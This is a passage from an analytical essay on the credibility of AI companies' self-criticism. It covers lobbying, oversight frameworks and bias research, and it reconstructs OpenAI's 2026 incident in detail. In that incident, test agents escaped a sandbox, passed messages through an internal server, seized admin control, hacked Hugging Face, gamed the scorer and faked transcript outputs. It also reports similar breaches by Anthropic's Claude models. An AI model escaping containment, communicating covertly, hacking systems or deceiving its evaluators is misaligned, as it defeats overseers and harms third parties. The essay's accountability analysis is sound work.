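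He is less convincing when he objects that Amodei's proposals all benefit Anthropic. A good safety rule ought to favour whichever company already takes more care. His objection would be stronger if Anthropic opposed rules that went against its interests.

### Companies that mark their own work

Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, makes a more systematic case for outside control. He takes six requirements for legitimate authority from political theory and rates how well six existing arrangements meet them, as strong, adequate, strained or failing. The table gives his ratings for the safety pledges of frontier companies, for the UK's AI Security Institute, which tests models before release, and for the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices that use AI.

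| Requirement | What it asks | Company pledges | UK institute | FDA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legitimacy | Could the people affected accept the reasons given for decisions? | Failing | Strained | Adequate |
| Accountability | Must the company justify itself to an independent body that can impose consequences? | Failing | Adequate | Strong |
| Corrigibility | Can outsiders correct or halt the system? | Strained | Failing | Strong |
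| Non-domination | Can the people affected challenge decisions? | Failing | Strained | Adequate |
| Subsidiarity | Does authority sit at the lowest level that works? | Strained | Adequate | Adequate |
| Resilience | Does the arrangement survive if one part fails? | Failing | Strained | Strained |

Company pledges are the least trustworthy form of self-criticism because the companies decide what counts as safe, test their own models against that standard and interpret the results. When Anthropic revised its Responsible Scaling Policy in May 2025, in ways some observers thought weakened it, no outside body could require the company to explain the changes. Nor did OpenAI have to answer to an outside body when it dissolved its team on controlling superhuman AI.

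Rost's rating of the pledges as "strained" on corrigibility looks too generous. He asks whether outsiders can stop a system, and they mostly can't stop one that belongs to a frontier company. He chose "strained" because companies do sometimes hold back their own models, but he concedes that another reviewer might choose "failing".

Rost devised the framework and did all the rating himself, so his results are one informed person's judgement. He also admits that he can't distinguish between two explanations for the poor marks. Company pledges may do badly because they are voluntary, which a legislature could change, or because the models are too capable for anyone to assess, in which case a government inspector would struggle as well.

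His comparison with nuclear inspection shows why the second explanation is worrying. An inspector can count centrifuges and find traces of uranium without having to match the intelligence of what she inspects. Someone testing an AI model can show that it has a dangerous ability but can't prove that it lacks one, and some models can detect when they are being tested. Pachocki describes a similar difficulty from inside OpenAI. Outside control therefore requires people with skills and access close to an insider's, which again raises Karpf's question of who would pay them.

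### Checking the charge about lobbying

Alex Bores's accusation that companies warn in public and pay lobbyists to do the opposite has its strongest support in Massachusetts. In July the state Senate attached AI rules to a $575 million economic development bill (Daily Hampshire Gazette, *Senators pad $575 million economic development bill*, 2026). The rules would require independent evaluators to assess the catastrophic risks of leading companies' models at least every 120 days and publish their findings. The state could not use the findings to halt development (Ryan, *OpenAI Warns of Confusion as Massachusetts Readies Crackdown*, 2026).

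OpenAI objected that the Massachusetts reviews would delay models that help defend computer systems, and that differing state rules would cause confusion. It preferred the Illinois law, which requires an annual outside audit. Donnie Fowler, who runs OpenAI's state policy, compared the Illinois audit to a car inspection and the Massachusetts reviews to taking the engine apart.

The Illinois audit mainly checks whether a company follows its own safety guidelines and makes the disclosures the law requires, while the Massachusetts evaluators would judge the danger themselves. So although uniform rules are reasonable to want, OpenAI was defending the arrangement that Rost criticises, in which the company sets the standard. Its worry about delay is also somewhat unconvincing, because the state could not block a release whatever the evaluators found.

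Anthropic supported the Massachusetts proposal, and The Information's *Anthropic Splits From Google, OpenAI Over State AI Safety Bill* describes the company as at odds with other big technology companies. The proposal's reviews would apply to Anthropic too, so its support is some evidence against Karpf's view that it wants only rules that suit it. The evidence would be stronger if the evaluators could stop a release.

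OpenAI later moved towards Bores's position. In CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*, a spokesperson says the company supports the audit requirement in the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill in Congress, though not the whole bill. The requirement would have an independent organisation decide whether a developer's precautions keep catastrophic risk to an acceptable level, which goes well beyond the main purpose of the Illinois audit. OpenAI had never backed a federal mandate of this kind.

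However, Section 9(b) of the same bill would stop states from imposing their own duties on audits, risk transparency and incident reporting, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). Massachusetts could lose its reviews if the bill passed. Lori Trahan, one of the bill's sponsors, said in an explanation published on 19 November that more protective state laws would survive. OpenAI's lobbying on whether those laws survive will be better evidence of its intentions than its general support for audits.

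Sam Altman's record also gives Bores some support. In May 2023 he suggested to a Senate committee that a new agency should license the most capable models. Two years later he told another committee that requiring government approval would be "disastrous" (Gioino, 2026, *Give the American people a say in how AI develops*). He may have had good reasons to change his mind, but the change suited OpenAI.

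Bores also accused companies of working through trade associations, and a smaller case from New York illustrates this. In November Governor Kathy Hochul vetoed a bill that would have required chatbots to warn users that their answers may be inaccurate. Trade groups representing OpenAI and Meta had lobbied against it, according to WXXI News' *NY Gov. Hochul vetoes bill that would have required AI accuracy warnings* (2026), even though ChatGPT already displays such a warning. The bill had little to do with catastrophe, and Hochul shared the groups' concern about free speech, but the case suggests that an association may fight a rule that would require almost no change from a member.

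Federal lobbying disclosures offer limited evidence about whether AI developers work against their own warnings. Between July and September 2026, Anthropic reported spending $2.11 million on lobbying and OpenAI $1.53 million, a record quarter for both. OpenAI listed safety oversight and cybersecurity testing among its subjects, but Exame's *OpenAI, Anthropic e Nvidia batem recordes de gastos com lobby nos EUA* (2026) points out that listing a subject doesn't reveal which side a company took. The amounts alone can't show this either, because Anthropic, which asks for more regulation, spent more than OpenAI.

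Election spending is much larger. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) counts over $180 million from AI developers, executives and investors to political groups before the November elections. When Bores ran unsuccessfully for Congress, a group called Leading the Future spent $7.6 million against him. Its donors include OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the investor Marc Andreessen. Groups partly funded by Anthropic spent more than $10 million supporting Bores, according to AP's *A New York House primary has become an AI industry family feud* (2026).

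Leading the Future says that it favours regulation by Congress and that Anthropic has bought Bores. Brockman's donations are his own, so they don't prove that OpenAI as a company is hypocritical. Bores is not a neutral witness either. He is right about OpenAI in Massachusetts, but he would be wrong to include the whole industry, because Anthropic lobbied there for what it asks for in public.

### The charge that fear protects the biggest companies

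Critics who think the warnings are overblown often say that frightened legislators will write rules that only the largest companies can afford to follow. David Sacks, Trump's technology adviser, accused Anthropic in October 2025 of pursuing regulatory capture through fear-mongering, and blamed it for a wave of state laws that he said was hurting start-ups.

Andreessen set out the argument more fully in *Why AI Will Save the World* (2023). He borrowed an old story about Prohibition in America, in which Baptists campaigned against alcohol because they thought it wicked, while bootleggers supported the ban because it removed their legal competitors. Andreessen thinks AI has both kinds of people, and that the bootleggers include chief executives who want government protection from new competitors.

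The economic reasoning is sound. Suppose a safety law costs each company $10 million a year. That is about 0.02% of the $50 billion in annual revenue that OpenAI reported to investors in September, but half the revenue of a start-up that earns $20 million. The law could drive the start-up out of business even if no one intended it to.

But legislators know this and have mostly exempted small companies. California's and New York's safety laws apply only to the largest developers, as The New Republic's *The AI Industry Is Spending an Insane Amount* explains. A failed Utah bill would have put its heaviest duties on companies earning at least $500 million a year. A well-funded new competitor may eventually cross such thresholds, and a company that gives its models away could cross them without earning much from each user. Those concerns are real but much narrower than a threat to every start-up.

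OpenAI and Google opposed the Massachusetts reviews that Anthropic welcomed, which is evidence against the charge that the big companies share a plan to keep others out by spreading fear. The charge could still apply to Anthropic alone, which might gain if its main rivals had to pay for precautions it already takes. Karpf and Sacks roughly agree on that, but Karpf concludes that the government should write tougher rules without Anthropic's help, while Sacks wants fewer rules. Which of them is right depends on how dangerous the technology is, not on whether Anthropic would gain.

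Andreessen has an interest too. His firm invests in OpenAI and many smaller AI companies, and it is a main funder of Leading the Future, according to WUWM's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (2026).

### The charge of marketing

A warning that a product could end the world also suggests that the product is extraordinarily powerful. The linguist Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna argue in *The AI Con* (2025) that predictions of doom and paradise feed the same hype, and that both distract from current harms such as surveillance and bad working conditions. On this view, an investor who reads that a company's researchers fear their own models may conclude that the company is undervalued.

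In September 2026 this general suspicion became the specific suspicion that Amodei's call to slow down was a ploy to promote Anthropic's coming share sale. Alberto reports that reading but rejects its main inference, because Amodei asked for safety regulation long before he had the power to influence it, and a man who has to satisfy investors can still care about other things. Outlook India found no evidence that he had timed his essay for the sale.

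OpenAI's behavior is evidence against the marketing theory. Pachocki's essay was as alarming as Amodei's, yet *OpenAI заработала рекордные $10 млрд за квартал* (2026) reports that OpenAI has postponed its own share sale until 2027. But OpenAI was still raising money privately, so it had a reason to impress investors.

The same report says that investors had asked for more Anthropic shares than were on offer, so the warnings evidently didn't frighten them away. This weakens the claim that the warnings were a brave sacrifice, though it doesn't show that they were advertising. Companies selling shares in the United States must also disclose serious risks, so a frank statement about danger can protect them if shareholders sue later.

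Newport suspects that AI companies are driven more by ideology than by salesmanship. A computer scientist, he doubts that agents built on language models can become superintelligent. He thinks the recent break-ins involved a narrow class of agents that had hacking tools, weakened safeguards and few limits on their actions, and that ran for days without supervision. He says ordinary coding agents have caused little trouble, and cites an OpenAI review of tens of millions of interactions between these agents and its models, which found no severe incident. He guesses that the companies keep developing the dangerous kind because their leaders half-believe that superintelligence will save the world or destroy it.

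His distinction is useful because it gives legislators something specific to regulate, such as agents with hacking tools and no supervision, whereas the warning that "AI could kill everyone" does not. Unlike most sceptics of superintelligence, he wants the companies to stop racing to strengthen these agents, which is close to what Coxon wants. He also says stopping would cost them almost nothing, but he may underestimate how much customers will pay for agents that work unsupervised.

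### The argument about China

The American government's main objection to slowing down is that China would not. On the day Coxon resigned, Treasury secretary Scott Bessent said that if China pulled ahead on AI, "then nothing else matters", according to Axios. The argument is a serious one, because if advanced AI brings military superiority, a country that pauses alone might have to accept rules written by a country that kept going, and it could not easily recover its position.

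The argument is strongest against a long pause by the United States alone, which few of the insiders have proposed. It's weaker against a short delay, because if American companies are nine months ahead, for example, they can spend three of those months on safety and still lead. The argument also doesn't address the danger that Amodei and Pachocki fear most, that a developer loses control of its own system, since coming first wouldn't prevent that.

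The objection about China has almost no force against rules that don't slow anyone down. The Utah bill would have made large developers publish safety plans, report incidents within 15 days and let whistleblowers sue. In February the White House told the leader of the state's Senate that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill. The bill then died in the Senate, although a House committee had passed it without dissent. The administration may have feared dozens of conflicting state laws, but that is a separate objection from the one about China.

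The Chinese state press treated the call for pacing as a threat. *Global Times*, which belongs to the Communist Party's *People's Daily*, wrote that Amodei's plan would use "technological barriers and regulatory monopolies" to preserve American dominance and shut China out of global rule-making, according to Alberto. The newspaper often echoes official thinking, but its editorials don't set out the government's negotiating position.

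Bessent fears that America would slow down while China caught up, whereas *Global Times* objects that a shared slowdown would preserve America's lead. An agreement with good inspection would address Bessent's fear but not the newspaper's objection, because the country that is behind loses more from a freeze. China would probably want something in return, such as access to chips.

Critics who want outsiders to decide would be leaving the decision to these governments. The US government may soon change its approach, since Democrats won both houses of Congress in November and have promised to investigate AI companies (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). Trump can still veto any bills they pass.

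### What experiments show about self-interest

Both groups of critics assume that people judge badly when they have something to gain. The economists Linda Babcock and George Loewenstein review some of the best evidence in *Explaining Bargaining Impasse* (1997). In their experiments, pairs of students read the same 27 pages of material from a real Texas lawsuit, in which an injured motorcyclist had sued a driver for $100,000. One student played the motorcyclist and the other the driver. Before they tried to settle, each privately wrote down a fair settlement and guessed what a judge would award, with a bonus for accuracy.

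The students who played the motorcyclist guessed about $14,500 higher on average than those who played the driver, and the settlements they considered fair were about $17,700 higher. In a later version, some students learned their role only after reading the material. Of those pairs, 6% failed to settle, compared with 28% of pairs who knew their roles from the start. The bias therefore seems to arise largely while people take in the evidence. People at AI companies usually already work there and own shares in the company when they read its test results.

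Babcock and Loewenstein found that warning students about the bias didn't help, because the students expected to find it in their opponents and not in themselves. Asking them to list the weaknesses in their own case cut failures to settle from 35% to 4%. This counts against dismissing self-criticism, because listing one's own weaknesses is a form of it. But the students had to name specific weaknesses and, unlike developers, had no careers to protect.

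In *Conflict of Interest and the Intrusion of Bias* (2010), Don Moore, Lloyd Tanlu and Max Bazerman studied the position of auditors. Participants read identical information about a fictional company for sale. Some played the buyer or the seller, and others played an auditor working for one of them. The auditors reported a value to their client and then gave a private estimate, earning money if it was close to that of impartial experts.

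Bazerman, Moore and Loewenstein reported in *Why Good Accountants Do Bad Audits* (2002) that auditors' private estimates of a company's value favoured their clients, even when the auditors were paid to be accurate. Sellers' auditors valued the company about 30% higher than buyers' auditors did. If the auditors had merely been flattering their clients, paying them for accuracy should have removed the gap, so they apparently believed their own slanted figures.

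This supports both Karpf's picture of an honest man with warped judgement and his worry about evaluators whom the company pays. Playing a part for an hour differs from having a career, so nobody should apply the 30% to an AI company. The direction of the bias matters more than its size. Auditors were too lenient with their clients, so the experiments suggest that insiders will judge their own models to be safer than they are.

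Self-serving bias gives less support to critics who think that insiders exaggerate the danger. An AI company gains if people think its technology is powerful, so its staff may well overestimate that power, but the company has nothing obvious to gain from people thinking it can't control what it builds. The bias would therefore tend to make staff believe that AI is enormously important and that their own employer is unusually well suited to handle it. Much of what Amodei writes fits that pattern, but Hubinger's admission that Anthropic has no plan for aligning superintelligence fits it much less well.

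### What software and AI workers report

Studies of workers suggest that many notice ethical problems but can't do much about them. David Widder and colleagues (2023), in *It's about Power*, surveyed 115 software engineers and interviewed 21 across five continents. The engineers' concerns ranged from simple bugs to whether their industry should exist, and included military uses, surveillance and advertising. Insecure personal circumstances and their employers' incentives limited what they could do, and even people with some authority often failed to resolve a concern. The participants volunteered and came from many kinds of organisation, so the study describes the obstacles but doesn't establish how common they are at a frontier developer.

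*Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (Sanna Ali and colleagues, 2023) reports interviews with 25 people whose job was to bring AI ethics into their companies' products. It found that companies' stated policies often had little connection with practice. Companies put product launches first, managers rewarded what they could measure, and frequent reorganisations broke up the relationships that ethics staff relied on. Employees who raised problems took on much of the risk themselves, especially if they came from a marginalised group. The sample probably overrepresents frustrated employees, but these people were responsible for making the policies work, so they were well placed to see where they failed.

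Both studies came out before the attack on Hugging Face made frontier developers take some of these worries more seriously. The writer Jasmine Sun has interviewed researchers at the frontier companies more recently. She told Zershaaneh Qureshi in June 2026 that she had spoken off the record with friends, acquaintances and strangers, for about an hour each. She asked what advice they would give an ordinary 17-year-old with average grades. Almost everyone said that they had no idea, and that it was a frightening time because there might not be many jobs left.

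Some carried on because they were optimistic about what AI would do for humanity, some because they thought it was coming whatever they did, and some because they wanted to secure their own future before a "permanent underclass" formed. A few influential people in the wider AI scene told her they didn't care whether humans stay in charge, or would even prefer AIs to be in charge, though she doesn't think this view is common inside the companies.

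Sun doesn't say how many people she interviewed, she didn't choose them at random, and nobody can check her account because they spoke off the record. Her interviews can show that these attitudes exist, but not what share of staff holds them. They are still some evidence against the charge that the companies' public gloom is only marketing. If it were, researchers should have been more cheerful off the record, but they weren't, at least about jobs. The interviews are weaker evidence about extinction, which Sun's question didn't cover.

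*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace et al., 2024) surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences. Depending on how the question was worded, between 38% and 51% put at least a 10% chance on advanced AI leading to outcomes as bad as human extinction. Estimates like Hubinger's are therefore not limited to people with shares in Anthropic. However, most researchers who received the survey didn't answer, and those who worry may have been more likely to respond. Respondents also had no special ability to forecast, so the survey is evidence that the fear is widespread but not that it is correct.

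### When an admission counts for more

An AI company's self-criticism is more credible when it damages the company's own interests. American courts apply a similar rule. They usually exclude second-hand statements, but they make an exception when the speaker is unavailable to testify and the statement was so damaging to his own interests that a reasonable person would have made it only if he believed it.

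Suppose an outsider thinks there is a 30% chance that a company's monitoring is failing. The company would admit this half the time if it were true, but only 5% of the time if it were false, because the admission is embarrassing. An admission should therefore raise her estimate to about 81%. Now suppose the company says only that AI is dangerous and somebody should act. It would say this 80% of the time if its monitoring were failing and 60% of the time if it were working, so her estimate should rise only to about 36%.

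Many of the warnings of 2026 are of the vaguer kind, and the critics are right to discount them. Pachocki's admission that OpenAI can rely less and less on reading its models' reasoning deserves much more weight, because it undermines the safety method the company had relied on most. A resignation also deserves much more weight when the speaker gives up her shares, as Coxon did, though this is better evidence that she is sincere than that she is right.

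Executives who know that confessions are persuasive can exploit this rule by admitting a small fault to gain trust on a larger matter. An admission also counts for less when the news was about to come out anyway. OpenAI's August report on the Hugging Face attack was damaging, but Hugging Face had already disclosed the break-in, so OpenAI would have found it hard to stay silent.

A motive is a good reason to check a claim, but it can't show that the claim is false. Tobacco companies had a financial motive to deny that smoking causes cancer, but research on smokers, not that motive, showed they were wrong. If having an interest disqualified a speaker, it would also disqualify Andreessen, who owns part of OpenAI, and Bores, whom Anthropic's money helped, along with almost everyone who knows much about frontier AI.

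### Where the four views part

Some people defend building frontier AI, while others defend staying in the field to improve it, leaving the field, or distrusting everyone inside it. They would make more progress by debating three questions of fact than by arguing about character, as they often do.

1. **Do companies that investigate themselves find serious faults and disclose them?** An employee who stays is betting that they do, since her influence depends on managers wanting to know. Critics such as Karpf would expect companies to publish mainly what outsiders already know or would soon discover. The most informative cases are therefore those in which a company revealed a fault that nobody else could have found.

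2. **Do rules that companies write for themselves hold when they become expensive?** Amodei needs them to, because Anthropic can't improve its competitors' behaviour with promises that it drops under pressure itself. Coxon left because he expected the race to win. A rule that a company followed when it cost nothing is no evidence either way.

3. **Does self-scrutiny lead to outside oversight or displace it?** A company's own tests may give legislators a standard to copy and evidence that they need one. They may also let legislators feel that somebody is already dealing with the problem. OpenAI's support for federal audits could turn out either way, depending on whether Congress adds them to the states' rules or uses them to replace stricter ones.

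## What companies found when they investigated themselves

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model that then ran ChatGPT. The new version was sycophantic, meaning that it told people what they wanted to hear. It flattered users, agreed with their doubts, fed their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. Users complained almost at once. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April, then published a brief explanation the next day and a fuller account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), on 2 May.

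Before the release, some of OpenAI's expert testers had said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, though none had named sycophancy as the problem. OpenAI had no pre-release test for sycophancy. Its automated tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. OpenAI gave these results more weight than the testers' concerns, and later called this the wrong decision. OpenAI thought that a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had contributed to the sycophancy by weakening the signal that kept flattery in check.

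OpenAI promised to block launches over problems of this kind, even when its metrics looked good. It also promised to give hands-on testers more weight, test for sycophancy and announce even small updates. It kept at least the promise to test for sycophancy, and reported scores in the safety testing document it published with GPT-5 that August. The episode passes the working test of self-scrutiny, since OpenAI named a specific mistake and changed something. But OpenAI was explaining a fault that users had found and the public already knew about, and no outsider checked its explanation. The new rule also covered only launches, and OpenAI's worst failure of the following year mainly involved a model it never meant to launch.

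### The warnings before the Hugging Face attack

To measure how well its models can break into computers, OpenAI runs them as agents in a sandbox, an environment that is supposed to be sealed off from the internet. It switches off some of the usual safeguards to see what the models can do. In July 2026, agents got out of the sandbox and broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI's technical report, published on 26 August, shows that its staff had seen signs of trouble for about six weeks before the break-in.

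In May, agents in training runs were given tasks they could not finish because they could not access the files they needed. Some began leaving notes for one another on Artifactory, an internal server that supplied them with software, and by 26 May some had used the server to reach the internet. Around that time, a team at OpenAI saw the notes and the forbidden internet access. OpenAI does not identify the team or say whom the team told.

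On 27 June, a security tool flagged scanning of the research network. Responders traced the activity to ExploitGym, a test of whether models can find and exploit security holes. They also found that the agents were using Artifactory as a message board and as a way into other parts of the network. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the test.

That decision looks worse now than it probably did then. ExploitGym exists to make models hack, so an alarm about hacking could easily have looked like the test working as intended.

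What happened a week later is harder to explain. Artifactory crashed under the agents' traffic late on 4 July, and the next day responders found that agents had taken administrator-level control of it. The responders took the server offline, revoked the agents' credentials, rebuilt the server and closed the security holes they knew about. They also reported the flaw to JFrog, which makes the software. The hacking tests resumed on 7 July. On 8 July, agents reached the internet through a different hole and set up a new message board, and between 11 and 13 July they broke into Hugging Face.

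OpenAI says that when its staff rebuilt the server, the leaders responsible for responding to incidents did not know about the message board or understand why it mattered that agents were communicating. Yet responders had identified the board on 27 June, and another team had seen it a month earlier. People at OpenAI had most of the information they needed, but it had not reached those who could have put it together.

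*Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke et al., 2026) summarises the view of a scientific panel set up by the UN General Assembly that engineers saw some unauthorised traffic in May but did not understand its wider significance until an audit in July. OpenAI's own account reflects slightly worse on the company, because its responders understood a good deal by 27 June, though they apparently didn't foresee where it could lead.

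Besides leaving a security gap open, the delay may have let the model that carried out most of the attack learn to communicate through unintended channels. That model was in training while the message board and the internet access existed, and OpenAI later found that training had sometimes rewarded agents for using such channels. If someone had stopped this in May, the model might never have learned to do this.

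Rosenbacke and colleagues define control as the ability of particular people to detect a serious problem, challenge a decision, and stop or reverse it in time. In June OpenAI detected the problem and could have stopped the test, but it seems nobody had the job of challenging the decision to carry on.

### How the public found out

Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July without knowing whose agents were responsible. The next day OpenAI, as a customer, asked whether its own data was affected. On 19 July, another alarm led OpenAI's staff to agents that had broken into the company's research servers. On 20 July, the staff found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and contacted Hugging Face about cancelling them. Hugging Face had already cancelled two of them while dealing with the break-in. In *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, the software developer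 Simon Willison (2026) calls this his favourite detail because it was how OpenAI learned that it was responsible.

OpenAI told the public the following day. That was quick once it knew, but it was eight days after the attack ended, and the victim had spoken publicly first.

OpenAI's statement of 21 July was favourable to the company. OpenAI (2026) wrote that its security team had "discovered this anomalous activity internally". This was true of the 19 July alarm, but that concerned OpenAI's own servers. The statement credited Hugging Face with detecting and stopping the attack on its side, but a hurried reader could have concluded that OpenAI had caught that attack too. It also described the test environment as "highly isolated", although responders had found agents in control of part of it two weeks earlier. It left out the May sighting, the June alarm and the July crash, and invited security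 teams to apply for access to OpenAI's models.

OpenAI called these findings preliminary, and on 28 July it added that agents had also used accounts on four other services during the attack. On 5 August, at the Black Hat security conference, it said that agents had been using unofficial message boards since May. The technical report followed three weeks later, and Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) led with the warnings that the company had failed to act on. The first public mention of message boards came about ten weeks after the internal team's sighting. Gradual discovery can't explain all of that delay, because staff had investigated both the June alarm and the July crash at the time.

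Some of OpenAI's statements also need close reading. On 28 July it said that no model planned for upcoming release had taken part in exploiting Hugging Face. In August it added that a model related to its next model, Astra, had regained administrator control of OpenAI's own server on 19 July. The related model had different final training and was not meant for release. The July statement was still correct, because it covered only Hugging Face, but the August disclosure might have surprised someone who had relied on it.

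### What OpenAI admitted in August

The details of the human failure are more damaging than the technical report's mild summary. In that summary, OpenAI writes that "with the benefit of hindsight", some early signals could have led to an earlier response.

First, OpenAI had set its agents many tasks that may have been impossible. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, including 198 that no model had ever solved. Those 198 made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. OpenAI had also let some agents work for far longer than its products allow, and the longer they worked, the more likely they were to join in.

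OpenAI's training had also rewarded some of the behaviour that the company later had to contain. When a model got a task right by copying a hidden answer or breaking into part of its environment, the training program sometimes counted this as success, which made the model more likely to do it again. Cheating became more common over the training runs that led to the attack. OpenAI discovered this afterwards by searching millions of records of what its models had done and written.

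Before agents broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI used automated monitors to read its models' reasoning, but mostly on the coding agents its own staff used and much less during training and tests. It now says its current monitor would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in.

OpenAI offers that last claim as both an admission about July and a reassurance about the future, but it is weaker as a reassurance. OpenAI expanded and revised its monitoring after learning what the agents had done, so the attack is no longer a fair test of the new monitoring. The monitor also depends on reading a model's reasoning, which Pachocki says is becoming less reliable. An alert alone would not have been enough, because OpenAI received one on 27 June and let the test continue.

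As one of its planned changes, OpenAI now expects on-call teams to pause the activity behind a serious alert unless they can show within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. Under this rule, staff in June would have had to justify continuing the test rather than stopping it. Saying "this is a hacking test" would not have been enough, because agents really were scanning the network.

Rosenbacke and colleagues propose judging promises like this by whether they include a named person who owns the decision, a date, a number that someone else can measure, and a way to stop that somebody has used or tested. (Three of them work on tools for reviewing decisions, so they have an interest in companies keeping such records.) OpenAI gives a number, 30 minutes, and it stopped the hacking tests once it understood what was happening in July. But it doesn't name anyone who will own these decisions. Several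 of the other measures, including the list of behaviours that staff must report upwards, are still in development and have no completion date.

OpenAI describes the report as mainly technical. The company is still reviewing how its staff handled the early signs, and no outsider is known to be checking that review.

### What outsiders could check

OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how to keep control of AI systems that may misbehave, to examine the agents' conduct. Their report appeared on the same day as OpenAI's and had 91 pages to OpenAI's 37, according to Fortune (2026). Ryan Greenblatt (2026) of Redwood, one of the three investigators, writes in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that OpenAI gave them about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' unedited reasoning, and let them talk to its staff. They took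 no payment. In METR's version of the report, which beSpacific (2026) republished, the investigators say they spent six days in total on OpenAI's premises and that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions except where they say so.

The access was unusually good, and Greenblatt calls it an excellent precedent. But the investigators had agreed to examine only how the agents behaved, reasoned and worked together. They did not assess OpenAI's safeguards, how far the agents had got into its systems, how well it had investigated, or whether its planned fixes would work. They also did not see OpenAI's report before it came out, so they can't vouch for it.

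For the outsiders with the best access, almost all the data came from 7 to 13 July, a period that OpenAI chose. It began after the server was rebuilt and ended before the alarm of 19 July. It excluded the May sighting, the decision of 27 June and the response to the crash, so the outsiders never examined the human mistakes that matter most here.

Within that period, the investigators gave a different account of why the agents attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI had said in July that its models were stealing the answers to the test. The investigators found that agents had worked out a general way to cheat within four hours, but came to believe that the scoring program would fail them if the cheating was obvious. The reason agents most often wrote down for joining the attack was to learn how the scoring program worked, so that they could fool it. Better protection for the answers would have done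 little to remove that motive.

The investigators agreed with OpenAI that agents had mostly tried to deceive the automated scorer, and rarely people. They also looked for signs that agents had tampered with the transcripts, because their conclusions depended on those records. Agents had found a way to appear to run one command while running another, and more than 7% of the transcripts contained false outputs as a result. All the false outputs the investigators saw were tests that were easy to notice. Agents also tried to edit transcripts afterwards, but the investigators did not see them succeed in changing the original records.

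To assist its outside lawyers, OpenAI also hired the security company CrowdStrike to check its main findings. This arrangement can help an American company keep experts' work confidential.

Hugging Face, the target of the attack, needed nobody's permission to study its own servers. It published its account in late July, with contributions from OpenAI. Fortune (2026) reported that Adrien Carreira, who co-wrote the account, said the agent "wasn't trying to break things". His statement supports OpenAI's account, and it carries some weight because Hugging Face had good reason to be angry, though the two companies were working together by then. Hugging Face's records could show what the agents had done on its servers, but not what OpenAI's staff had known in June.

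The UN panel of 40 independent experts published its brief on 21 September. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), which announced the brief, describes it as an assessment of the breach in the context of wider research. The announcement mentions no inspection at OpenAI, so the panel probably relied heavily on what others had published. The panel had less information than METR and Redwood, but no agreement with OpenAI prevented it from discussing safeguards, and it was much blunter about them.

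The panel's immediate lesson is that OpenAI overlooked basic cybersecurity practices, while OpenAI had put more emphasis on previously unknown security holes. The agents did exploit such holes, but their takeover of the Artifactory server in June started from one set of credentials that many agents shared. Limiting how widely credentials are shared is ordinary good practice. Common Dreams' *After OpenAI Cyberattack, UN Panel Warns Current Guardrails Are 'Unraveling'* reports that the brief also lists failures in network isolation, monitoring and response.

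The panel also disagrees about how unusual the incident was. OpenAI calls it an "outlier scenario" that needed a rare combination of events. Yoshua Bengio, who co-chairs the panel, says researchers have seen misaligned goals elsewhere, which raises serious questions about how companies train agents. Fixing this environment removes much of the danger if OpenAI is right. But if Bengio is right, companies should expect similar trouble wherever they train agents the same way, and another company had already found some.

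Still, the public knows about the decision of 27 June because OpenAI disclosed it. Hugging Face couldn't have discovered it, and METR and Redwood had agreed not to look. This is evidence against the view, held by Karpf and others, that companies admit only what outsiders already know. They can fairly reply that OpenAI began explaining itself only after its victim had gone public, and that lawmakers and reporters would have kept asking how the agents got out.

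### Anthropic searches its own files

After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts of its own tests. Rosenbacke and colleagues report that Anthropic found three incidents in which Claude models had reached the internet from a test environment run by another company and broken into the systems of real organisations. Anthropic announced them on 30 July. The tests dated back to April, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). In September Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident.

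Of the faults in either company's record, these come closest to being ones that nobody else would have revealed. Anthropic seems to have looked for them without waiting for any of the three organisations to complain, and it published what it found.

But Anthropic looked only after a competitor's accident prompted it to. OpenAI made its disclosure on 21 July, so Anthropic's search and announcement took nine days at most. Anthropic could presumably have run a similar search in May or June with little effort, and it would have found at least the earliest incident. Outsiders can't tell whether it didn't suspect there was anything to find or didn't want to know.

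Ordinary spot checks would probably have missed the three incidents. If each took up one transcript, a person who read 1,000 transcripts at random would have had about a 2% chance of finding any of them. To find them, Anthropic had to search all the transcripts and know what to look for, which it learned from OpenAI's disclosure.

OpenAI's disclosure also made it easier for Anthropic to disclose its own incidents. Three break-ins would have drawn far more attention in June than in late July, when the press could compare them with a larger attack by a competitor's agents. Keeping quiet had also become riskier, because any organisation that found a strange intruder in its records now had a reason to suspect an AI company. So the case is only modest evidence that Anthropic would have disclosed the incidents unprompted.

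This gives some support to Amodei's idea of a race to the top, though Anthropic was responding to a failure rather than copying a good practice. After OpenAI published its failure, Anthropic checked whether it had failed in the same way. This could work even among companies that don't much care about looking responsible, as long as they're afraid of being next. But it depends on a company being willing to publish a failure first, and Hugging Face had left OpenAI with little choice.

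If the fourth incident was already in the files in July, Anthropic's first search found at most three quarters of the incidents they contained. The agents also got out of an environment that an outside company ran, so hiring outsiders to test a model doesn't guarantee that the test is safe.

Anthropic changed some of its practices afterwards. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), it said it had halted outside cybersecurity tests and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

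### The cases compared

The table separates the agents' takeover of OpenAI's own server from the attack on Hugging Face because different people noticed them and the public heard about them at different times.

| Case | Who detected the fault | Delay before disclosure | Outside check | Change made |
|---|---|---|---|---|
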